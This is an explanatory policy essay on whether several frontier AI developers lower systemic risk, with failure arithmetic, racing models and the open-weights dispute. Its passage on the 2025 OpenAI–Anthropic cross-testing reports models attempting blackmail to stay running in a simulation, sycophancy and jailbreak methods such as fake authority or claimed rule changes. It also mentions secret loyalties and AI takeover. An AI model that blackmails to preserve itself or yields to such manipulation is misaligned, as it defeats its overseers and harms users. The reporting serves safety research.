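# Whether having many AI developers lowers systemic risk, and what oversight is needed while regulation lags

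## What the two questions ask

A few dozen organisations train advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, and about three of them lead the field. Banks, hospitals, software firms and government offices build on those models or use them directly. Two policy disputes concern whether having many developers lowers systemic risk and what oversight is needed while regulation lags.

The first question is whether the public is safer when several independent developers train advanced AI than when one or two do. (A developer here is an organisation that trains the models, as distinct from the firms that build on them.) People who think so point out that if one developer's system fails, the others still work. People who doubt it reply that rivals train similar models by similar methods, so their systems may well fail together, and that competing developers are tempted to take risks they would refuse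 if they had no rivals.

The other dispute is about what oversight is needed during regulatory lag, the time between when a capability or risk appears and when someone can enforce a rule on it. Developers keep releasing models in the meantime. Interim oversight means checks on developers that apply until lasting law is in force. It could consist of voluntary promises, tests by third-party evaluators (outside organisations that look for dangerous abilities or behaviour in a developer's models), or binding controls that a government adopts as a stopgap. Some people want none of these and would rely on existing law.

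The two disputes are related because less interim oversight would be needed if having many developers reliably protected the public. But if one careless developer can cause systemic harm alone, each new developer is another that needs oversight.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

Both disputes concern systemic risk, which has two meanings in European law. The older one comes from finance. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which established the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy. The risk is to the system as a whole, so a single bank's collapse matters only to the extent that it damages the rest.

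Economists look for ways in which many institutions get into trouble at once. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the ESRB's scientific committee, lists five. Two, debt and the mismatch between short-term deposits and long-term loans, concern banks' balance sheets. The other three carry over readily to AI: common exposures (everyone faces the same hazard), interconnectedness (one failure drags down others) and lack of substitutability (a critical service has very few suppliers). One proposed measure, from *Computing the Probability of a Financial Market Failure* (2021), is the probability that any two of the world's largest banks default at the same time.

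The EU's AI Act instead applies the term "systemic risk" to individual models. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines it as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread widely through the firms that build on the models. The EU AI Act's *Article 51* classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has such capabilities, and a model is presumed to have them if its training used enough computation.

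So a model could carry systemic risk under the Act even if it were the only one in the world. Five near-identical models count as five risky models, whether or not they would fail together. A weaker model might not count at all, even if it had a flaw that spread through half the continent's hospitals.

EU judges have already interpreted a similar term in the Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms. According to Palumbo's *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, the court in *Amazon v. European Commission* (2025) took "systemic risks" in that act to mean large-scale societal risks and rejected the analogy with finance. Carey's *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the AI Act's version of the term builds uncertainty into the law when it should have resolved it.

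Systemic risk, defined broadly enough for both traditions, is the risk of harm to a whole sector or society, beyond one firm and its customers. This covers a single model that causes a disaster and a set of mediocre models that all fail at the same time.

Correlated failure means that separate systems fail together more often than they would by chance. A common cause is one fault, supplier, method or event that makes several of them fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines the term in nearly the same words for the parts of a nuclear plant. In a monoculture, nominally separate systems are so alike that they share their weaknesses. Failures can also be correlated because one sets off the next. *Network versus portfolio structure in financial systems* (2013) distinguishes these sources of correlation for banks: links between banks produce cascades, but banks with no links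 and no shared assets can still default in the same period by chance.

### Who the developers are

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The number of organisations that make one depends on how close to that level a model must be to qualify. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three US companies that began as model makers (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and four US technology giants with their own models (Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia). However, Gul regards the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

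China has dozens of AI developers. Gul names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, among many others. Their origins are much more varied than those of the American companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it trained entirely on Chinese chips.

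Several Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. These models trail the best closed models by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

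Rankings based on users' votes give a different order. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Google held the top three places on the Arena leaderboard for the third week of November, with Meta fourth, Anthropic seventh and Moonshot's best model 22nd. Votes measure what people like rather than capability, and the gaps between adjacent ranks were tiny.

Gul praises China's spread of AI developers for having "no single point of failure", meaning that the country can stay competitive even if one or two companies falter. Whether the same spread makes anyone safer is a separate question, which some arithmetic can help answer.

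### Five developers

Suppose there are five developers, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. The 2% is invented, but the argument holds for other values. Suppose also that their failures are independent, so one developer's failure doesn't change the chance of another's.

If the harm requires all five companies to fail, its yearly chance is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. If one failure is enough, the chance with the same companies and failure rates is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, which is 30 million times higher. A single developer would pose a 2% risk in either case, so adding four more makes the first kind of harm almost impossible and the second nearly five times as likely. Each company would have to cut its own risk to about 0.4% to bring the 9.6% back down to 2%.

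Independence is a strong assumption, though, and engineers who build backup systems have long distrusted it. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that failures with a shared cause matter because they can defeat redundancy, with the spare part breaking along with the part it was meant to replace. The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, which assigns a fixed fraction of each component's risk to a cause that makes them all fail at once.

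Let that fraction be a tenth. Each developer's 2% then divides into 0.2% from the common cause and 1.8% of its own. All five fail if the common cause strikes, or if it doesn't and all five fail separately anyway:

0.002 + 0.998 × 0.018⁵ ≈ 0.2%

That is about 600,000 times the earlier figure. The probability that at least one developer fails is 1 − 0.998 × 0.982⁵, or about 8.9%. This is slightly lower than before because some failures that would have happened in different years now happen in the same year.

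| Developers | All fail, independent | All fail, a tenth of risk shared | At least one fails, independent | At least one fails, a tenth of risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.23% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0.20% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0000003% | 0.20% | 9.6% | 8.9% |

When developers share a common cause of failure, the second developer provides nearly all the protection against total failure. The third adds a little, and the fourth and fifth add almost nothing, because adding developers can't reduce the risk below the 0.2% they share. Each additional developer also raises the chance that at least one fails. Shrinking the common cause does more than adding further developers. If it made up a hundredth of each developer's risk instead of a tenth, the chance of total failure would drop to 0.02%.

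It would be easy to make too much of the 600,000 ratio. It is large because it compares 0.2% with a tiny probability, and 0.2% is still only a tenth of the risk from a lone developer. It also depends on requiring all five developers to fail. Under the finance measure, which requires only that any two fail together, the probability is 0.38% a year for independent developers and 0.51% for developers with the common cause, so correlation raises the risk by only about a third.

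Many harms fit neither extreme, because users divide themselves among developers. If each of the five serves a fifth of all users, and harm is proportional to the number of users affected, the average yearly loss is 2% of the total, the same as with a single developer serving everyone. But the number of developers changes how often losses occur and how large they are. A single developer's failure causes a total loss in one year out of fifty, while with five independent developers some loss occurs in about one year in ten, almost always of a single fifth, and losing everything at once is very rare (0.2% if they share the common cause).

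Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how the harm from failures adds up. *Network versus portfolio structure in financial systems* considers the case in which several banks failing together do more harm than the same banks failing one after another, and diversity among banks is valuable in that case. The same holds for AI if hospitals can cope with losing a fifth of their systems but not all of them. For example, if harm rises with the square of the share lost, five independent developers cut the expected harm to about a fifth of a lone developer's, and even with the common cause it stays under a third. But if the first failure does most of the damage, say by destroying public trust in the whole technology, spreading users across developers makes things worse.

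All of this assumes the 2% stays fixed. Competition might well raise or lower it, and much of the dispute over numbers is about that effect.

### Which harms need every developer to fail

The case for having many developers is strongest for service outages. When one company's servers go down, its customers can turn to another's, so work stops only if they all fail. This assumes that customers can switch. In a policy note drawn from their report, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues warn that changing AI providers could be expensive for a firm whose supplier is in distress. Switching can also be slow, and a hospital that needs three weeks to do it still depends on its original supplier during that time. The argument also assumes that the rivals don't rely on the same underlying services. The ESRB's warning on *systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026)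 notes that the few AI providers depend in turn on cloud companies, open-source components and other widely used software. Cecchetti and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one security company's faulty update disabled millions of Windows machines at otherwise unconnected firms.

AI models can share a wrong judgement while every system keeps running. For example, lenders might use different AI models to assess the risk of a class of loan, and all buy those loans because the models underestimate the risk in the same way. Cecchetti and colleagues call the underlying condition model uniformity and observe that it is older than AI, since risk managers have long learned the same theory from the same textbooks. The divided-use arithmetic applies here, with harm rising steeply as more users make the same mistake. Having several developers helps to the extent that their models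 make different errors, which researchers can measure.

The other extreme is a single catastrophic release, in which a developer publishes, leaks or loses a model that can, for instance, find and exploit flaws in software that almost everyone runs. Four other developers' caution would not prevent the harm. The ESRB considers it likely that malicious actors will eventually get hold of such models "through leaks, theft, independent development, or open access", and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. More developers matter for this harm than for an outage, because everyone who reaches the dangerous level later counts too. On Raschka's figures, an open-weight model may be able to do by December what only closed frontier models can do in September, though an overall score is a rough guide to any particular dangerous skill. If interim oversight made four of the five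 developers perfectly safe but missed the fifth, the risk would still be 2%, the same as from a lone developer without oversight.

The number of developers has a less clear effect on the risk of a takeover of power, either by an AI system that has escaped human control or by people who command one. If one developer is far enough ahead, its failure alone could allow a takeover, and each additional developer in the race adds another chance of that happening. If several developers have systems of similar strength, the others might be able to resist, so a takeover would require them to fail as well. Much depends on whether they would resist, because systems trained in similar ways might have the same flaw as the one they were supposed to stop, and then having five would not be much better than having one.

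## The case that many developers make AI safer

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering whether to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. When journalists pressed OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman about this, he repeated that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune (2026). Many people in the industry agree, and some think it is good for safety as well as for customers. They make several arguments, each of which concerns a different kind of harm and assumes a different kind of independence among developers.

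### Customers can go elsewhere

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026), signed by more than 200 companies, makes the simplest argument for having many developers. The companies argue that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure" and leaves critical technology in a few companies' hands. Customers also risk depending on one provider and losing the knowledge they have built up with it. The signatories propose open weights. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep running it on its own machines even if the developer goes bankrupt or shuts down its service.

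Having an alternative supplier protects customers against outages and against a supplier that abuses its position, but it doesn't protect people who were never customers, such as the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack. Open weights make failures only partly independent. If a thousand hospitals each run their own copy of one open model, no single power cut can stop them all, but every copy makes the same errors of judgement. When the developer fixes a flaw, each hospital has to install the new version itself.

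### No single project holds all the power

Pluralists also worry about what a lone developer, or the government behind it, could do with its power. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines this worry in detail. It compares several competing Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) with a single merged project.

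A merged project would have more resources than any single company has, and no Western competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, because companies sell them partly to keep up with rivals, so everyone else would be left with weaker AI. Forethought expects the project to become closely entangled with the US government, since a government can work closely with only a limited number of projects and "there's only one President".

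The worst outcome on this view is a coup that leads to permanent dictatorship. A small group inside the project could keep the most capable systems for itself, or train them to have secret loyalties to particular people. Engineers at rival developers are among the few outsiders who could detect either.

Forethought considers several internal checks that might solve the problem, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or forbidding the project to lobby or invest in the media. It objects that these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so whoever ran the project could abandon them more easily than a company can ignore its rivals.

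This argument holds even if the developers' models are very similar. Five developers could train nearly identical models with identical flaws and still watch each other for abuses of power, as long as different people control each developer. But the developers also have to be politically independent, because five companies that all depend on one government for contracts and permits may do little to stop that government from abusing its power.

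Someone also has to keep the developers roughly equal in strength. Forethought concedes that power might concentrate heavily even with several projects. If AI begins to automate its own development, the leader could pull so far ahead that the others stop mattering. Forethought's proposed countermeasures include outside oversight of the leader and a requirement that it sell cheap access to models near its best. The leader could also be required to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one.

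### What a merger would do to racing and security

Supporters of a merger usually argue that it would end the race between Western companies, which tempts them to neglect safety. Forethought accepts that it would reduce racing, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can race each other and regulation can restrain separate companies. Competition can also give companies reasons to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

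Merging Western AI projects could help or hurt the US in its race with China. Pooling all Western computing power might lengthen the American lead, which would let the US slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the US down by blockading Taiwan. The merged Western project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had sold it to the public as the way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause.

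Merging AI companies into a single national project might not improve information security, which here mostly means preventing the theft of model weights. There would be fewer security systems to defend, and the government would help defend them. But the project would attract more determined attacks, and attract them earlier. It could also grow so large that it offered thieves more targets than the separate companies had. For example, a project with 1,000 employees has more people to bribe or deceive than three companies with 100 each.

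Critics of this analysis object that a thief needs to succeed only once, so the security of several projects is only as good as that of the weakest. Suppose a spy agency has a 50% chance of stealing the model weights from a single merged project. If it has to divide its efforts among three companies, and its chance at each falls to 33%, it still has a 70% chance of getting at least one set of weights. Each company would have to hold the agency's chance to about 21% to bring the combined risk down to 50%. These numbers are hypothetical, and the company with the weakest security might not have the best model. For harms that one stolen model can cause alone, though, the security of the least careful developer seems to be a better measure of risk than the average.

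Forethought responds that several projects could all be secure enough, even if none were as secure as a single project could be, because the US government could provide strong security or force companies to pay for it. It adds that its authors are not security experts and that adequate security might be possible only for one project. The dispute is over whether a government would bring every developer up to standard, including the least willing.

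Forethought's best guess is that merging would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. It holds this view loosely and lists ways it could be wrong. For example, it puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many people do, and a reader with a higher estimate might prefer fewer developers. Forethought also thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen.

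Forethought's best guess also assumes that regulating the bad effects of Western racing is "pretty feasible". Nearly two years later, the US Congress had not regulated them. In September, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), the odds of any federal AI proposal passing before the end of the year were slim. Part of Forethought's case for several developers therefore depends on oversight that the US does not yet have.

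### More than one attempt at alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. In a January 2026 essay, the blogger Beren argued that this problem is more forgiving in a world of many comparable AIs than in one where a single AI takes control of everything. With a single AI, alignment has to work the first time, and people have hardly ever solved a hard problem without feedback from failed attempts. Beren thinks the alignment researchers of 2015 would almost certainly have failed if they had had to align GPT-4 without ever seeing it or its predecessors. Developers later aligned it reasonably well through several years of trial and error.

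Beren also expects a population of mostly aligned AIs to be able to contain a rogue one, much as societies contain criminals. The majority can shut the rogue down if attack and defence are about equally easy, but if attack is much easier, a single rogue can do immense damage or take over.

Beren says all this is highly speculative. A population of AIs that started out aligned might not stay that way, because AIs that spend some of their resources on helping humans might lose out to AIs that spend everything on their own growth.

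A single company that releases a new model every few months can learn by trial and error, but several companies can add something by trying different methods at the same time and comparing the results. This only helps if their methods differ, they learn about each other's failures, and the failures are small enough to recover from. The argument is therefore good for flaws like flattery or invented facts, but much weaker for a first failure that nobody survives.

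### Rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, to find blind spots in each company's own testing. Both published the results in August. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said such collaboration mattered more now that AI was at a "consequential" stage, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

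OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. The Claude models were best at following their standing instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3. They generally did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions when they had no web access. OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer one set of short questions, so they gave more correct answers but also more invented ones. The ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. The two companies had evidently chosen different trade-offs, and the test showed the drawbacks of both.

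Anthropic's findings about OpenAI's models were more worrying. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, o3 behaved best of all the models, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than Claude to help with misuse, including requests about biological weapons and terrorism. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, says that all the models would attempt blackmail to stay in operation when a simulated scenario gave them a strong motive and a clear opportunity.

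These results also bear on whether the two companies' models fail independently. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, models had to act as maths tutors without giving away the answer. The two best, Sonnet 4 and o3, failed in different ways. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or sympathy, such as a message from a "program director", but tended to accept claims that the rules had changed during the conversation. o3 tended to resist those claims but give in to the appeals. A customer who used each model to check the other could therefore have caught some failures that one model alone would have missed.

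But some prompts worked on at least five of the seven models in the test, and one calm request from a supposed fellow tutor fooled six. OpenAI also ran 13 simulated tasks that tempted models to deceive, 100 times each. It found almost no difference between the two companies' models, even though it had designed nearly all the tasks to catch its own smaller models. These results show that a weakness found in one company's models may well exist in another's, though tests this artificial can't show how often models fail together in real use.

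OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's results on OpenAI's reasoning models (those that work through a problem before answering) reinforced what it had already found internally, and that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities. It credited Anthropic with some unfamiliar scenarios, including ones about whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. The exercise therefore mostly confirmed existing findings, but confirmation from a competitor is more useful to the public than a company's assurance about itself. The testing was not fully independent, because Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the results, and a model used as a judge may miss faults in another model if it shares the same blind spot.

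Mutual testing could in principle guard against a single catastrophic release, the kind of harm that having more developers otherwise does least to prevent. But a rival developer would have to test the model before its release, and the 2025 exercise covered only models that were already public.

A later attempt had the same limit. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had come close to a new agreement. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short Chinese summary of that story, describes a legally binding deal that would have excluded unreleased models and barred each company from keeping the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the deal failed at the contracts stage and sees "a structural trap that no voluntary safety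 agreement can escape". One failed negotiation can't establish that, especially since the 2025 tests were voluntary and went ahead. Still, rivals can withdraw their cooperation at any time. Briefly reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon after the 2025 tests, in a dispute over terms of use.

Some cooperation continues. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust exemption. Claims Journal reports that two senators have nonetheless proposed a narrow exemption so that AI companies can share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data.

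### Open weights let anyone test a model

If weights were open, developers would not need a rival's permission to examine its models. The Microsoft letter argues that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas a broad community can examine an open model, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. It compares this with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The letter also argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. It asks governments to fund computing power for start-ups and researchers, and to keep "the frontier plural" by avoiding premature restrictions.

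The immediate cause of the letter was the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached American frontier performance, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2, including Nvidia, Amazon and, after some delay, OpenAI. Google also signed, but Anthropic did not.

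The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They also defend distillation, training one model on another's outputs, as a normal way to improve models. This defense is in tension with their case for having many developers, because a model trained on a competitor's outputs may have picked up the competitor's mistakes.

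Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

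Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, wide access seems at least as likely to help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. For cybersecurity, where defenders can sometimes fix a flaw in days, Anthropic prefers gated access. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early use of its cyber models to find and repair flaws, without handing over the weights.

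Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and critics quoted by The Next Web attribute its position to that. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes a better criticism of Anthropic, which is that the summer's most instructive incident, at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, involved OpenAI's models and no open weights. The incident is good evidence that closed models can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that open ones are safer.

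The two positions are closer than the public quarrel suggested, since both sides want to use evidence to decide how much protection a model needs. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants developers to test for the danger before release, and admits that this would work only if it happened worldwide, with the Chinese government's agreement. Waiting for a demonstrated harm is reasonable in most cases, because developers and users can correct the fault afterwards. But it would be too late if the harm were a pandemic and the model that helped to cause it were already on thousands of computers.

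## The case that more developers add danger

The calculation with five developers assumed that each one's yearly risk stays at 2%, however many rivals it has. Most people who think extra developers add danger reject that assumption, because they expect a company with rivals to take risks it would refuse if alone. In most of the mathematical models that economists and philosophers have built of this effect, some competition is more dangerous than none, but the results differ on how a third or a fifth competitor changes the danger.

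### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of skill between zero and a maximum, μ, then chooses how cautious to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus caution, finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's caution. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone, so a winner with a caution of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

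A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where nobody knows how skilled any team is, even their own. All n teams choose the same caution, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its caution by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But its AI is now riskier by ε, which matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

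s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Below 1, doubling the number of teams halves their caution. Each team is less likely to be the winner whose recklessness does the damage, so it has less to lose by being reckless, while the advantage it gains from neglecting safety stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where each team knows only its own skill and where all teams know every team's. When μ is 2, the largest possible skill advantage counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution. With that μ and an enmity of 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

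| What teams know about skill | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing how skilled the teams are adds danger because a team can then judge when cutting corners will help it win. If skill is public, the most skilled team always wins, but it has to lower its caution far enough that the runner-up won't try to win by being even less careful. When the two are close, that means giving up nearly all caution. Teams without this knowledge can't tell whether the race is close. However, when skill counts for little and enmity between teams is low, publishing everyone's skill can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

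Extra teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows only its own skill and μ is 10, the formulas give a 1.3% chance of disaster with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only unskilled teams take risks then, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be unskilled.

Whether more developers add danger therefore depends heavily on how much a developer can gain by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines this, and suggest steering research towards methods where taking risks brings little advantage. Their result also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster and that the race happens once. Dropping either assumption changes how extra competitors affect the risk.

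### Splitting a budget between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) treat reaching AGI sooner and making it safe as competing uses of the same scarce resources. When more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, each devotes a larger share of its own resources to speed. The industry moves faster, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when somebody achieves it.

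There is also a critical number of firms above which achieving AGI has a negative expected value for a firm, rather than a positive one. Firms race even then because, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

A hypothetical example shows how joining a dangerous race could be rational. Suppose four companies are racing to build AGI and have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, which a fifth company counts as a loss of 100. If the fifth stays out, it expects to lose 40. If it joins, the risk rises to 45%, but it gets a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 50 if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss is then 45 − 5.5 = 39.5, so it joins. Yet AGI would be a bad bet even for a company sure to win the race, with a 55% chance of gaining 50 and a 45% chance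 of losing 100.

This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster from advanced AI while spending billions to build it first, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone. It doesn't prove they are sincere, because an established company could also want rules that burden smaller competitors.

The policy results are less obvious. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk because firms spend some of them on safety, so limiting computing power could increase it. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for the remaining firms. A government project that put safety before speed could also help, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. If one firm could convincingly commit to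 going slowly, its rivals should respond by slowing down too.

The fixed pool of resources is a strong assumption. It holds when chips or expert researchers are scarce and a new company takes them from existing ones, but not for a company like Meituan, which had its own money and trained its model on Chinese chips that American developers weren't using.

### Why two rivals might be worse than five

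A year earlier, Polborn, one of the same three economists, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In the paper's model, each developer chooses how much to restrict its technology. Fewer restrictions make a stronger product, which is more likely to win the market. But if any developer loosens its restrictions past an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

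A lone developer would stay within the range it knew to be safe. When developers compete, the least careful one already determines the risk, so the others gain nothing by being more careful. They all end up as reckless as the one that most wants to win chooses to be.

Suppose the risk rises steadily as developers remove restrictions. Polborn shows that in the safest stable outcome the probability of catastrophe is

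P = 1 / (1 + [N² / (N − 1)] × [(1 + π/N) / (α × π)])

where N is the number of developers, π is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how decisive a stronger product is. If winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe costs and α is 30, the probability is 42% with two developers, 39% with three, 32% with five and 21% with ten.

More rivals help in Polborn's contest because a slight advantage is less likely to beat nine competitors than one. The harm a catastrophe does to each developer hardly changes, since "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". Any developer can set off the catastrophe, win or lose, so the expected harm to a developer from its own recklessness stays high however many rivals there are. In the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's recklessness does harm only if that team wins, so extra rivals reduce that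 expected harm.

The better assumption depends on the danger. The winning developer's precautions matter most if the worry is that the first superhuman AI will take over. But if the worry is that somebody will steal a model and use it to design a virus, the fourth-best model may work just as well, so the precautions of developers behind the leader may matter too.

Polborn's result is not very reassuring, though. It requires that developers value winning no more than they fear the catastrophe. It describes the best stable outcome, but everyone dropping all restrictions is always stable too. It also assumes that a new entrant is no more eager to win than the most eager existing developer, and a more eager one would bring everyone's standards down to its own. Finally, it assumes a single unknown limit, so five developers with the same restrictions are no more dangerous than one. If each system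 had a separate chance of going wrong, as in the five-developer arithmetic, adding developers would add risk even if it made each of them a little more careful.

### Putting numbers on the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how large these effects could be. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them. Going slower gives safety research time to catch up, but arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning the market.

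| Developers | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan measures the pressure to race by asking how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks, before a developer will accept the delay. A developer racing two others accepts it only if it lowers this hazard by at least 0.083. Of that, 0.0025 comes from impatience, 0.005 from ignoring the share of the hazard that falls on rivals, and 0.075 from the chance to take the prize from another developer. Under a common rule, only impatience remains, because the developers all arrive together.

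These results depend on assumed inputs. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability. The three-developer row is therefore an input, and the only result it offers is its comparison with the other rows. With a much more optimistic starting risk of 25%, a common rule still cuts the risk to 3.8%, so the direction of the result is the same.

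Gan also assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. If each new developer instead brings its own fixed hazard, developers may race less hard once there are more than three, as Polborn would predict. But total risk rises with each added developer, from one to five, because more developers could fail.

The commercial advantage of arriving early affects risk more than the number of owners does. Without that advantage, the same three developers would face a 12% risk even with no rule. Gan shows that publishing every capability discovery immediately would go further and slow developers to the pace of the common rule, since nobody could get ahead. This argument for openness applies poorly to actual open-weight releases, which usually come late, leave much of the research private, and help foreign rivals.

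### Whether rivals can restrain each other

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a reason why self-interested companies might keep racing even if racing is dangerous. In the race it models, the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and therefore cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so making the catastrophe worse doesn't slow anyone down. This is convincing if a company would suffer the same ruin whether it or its rival deployed, because waiting would then protect nobody.

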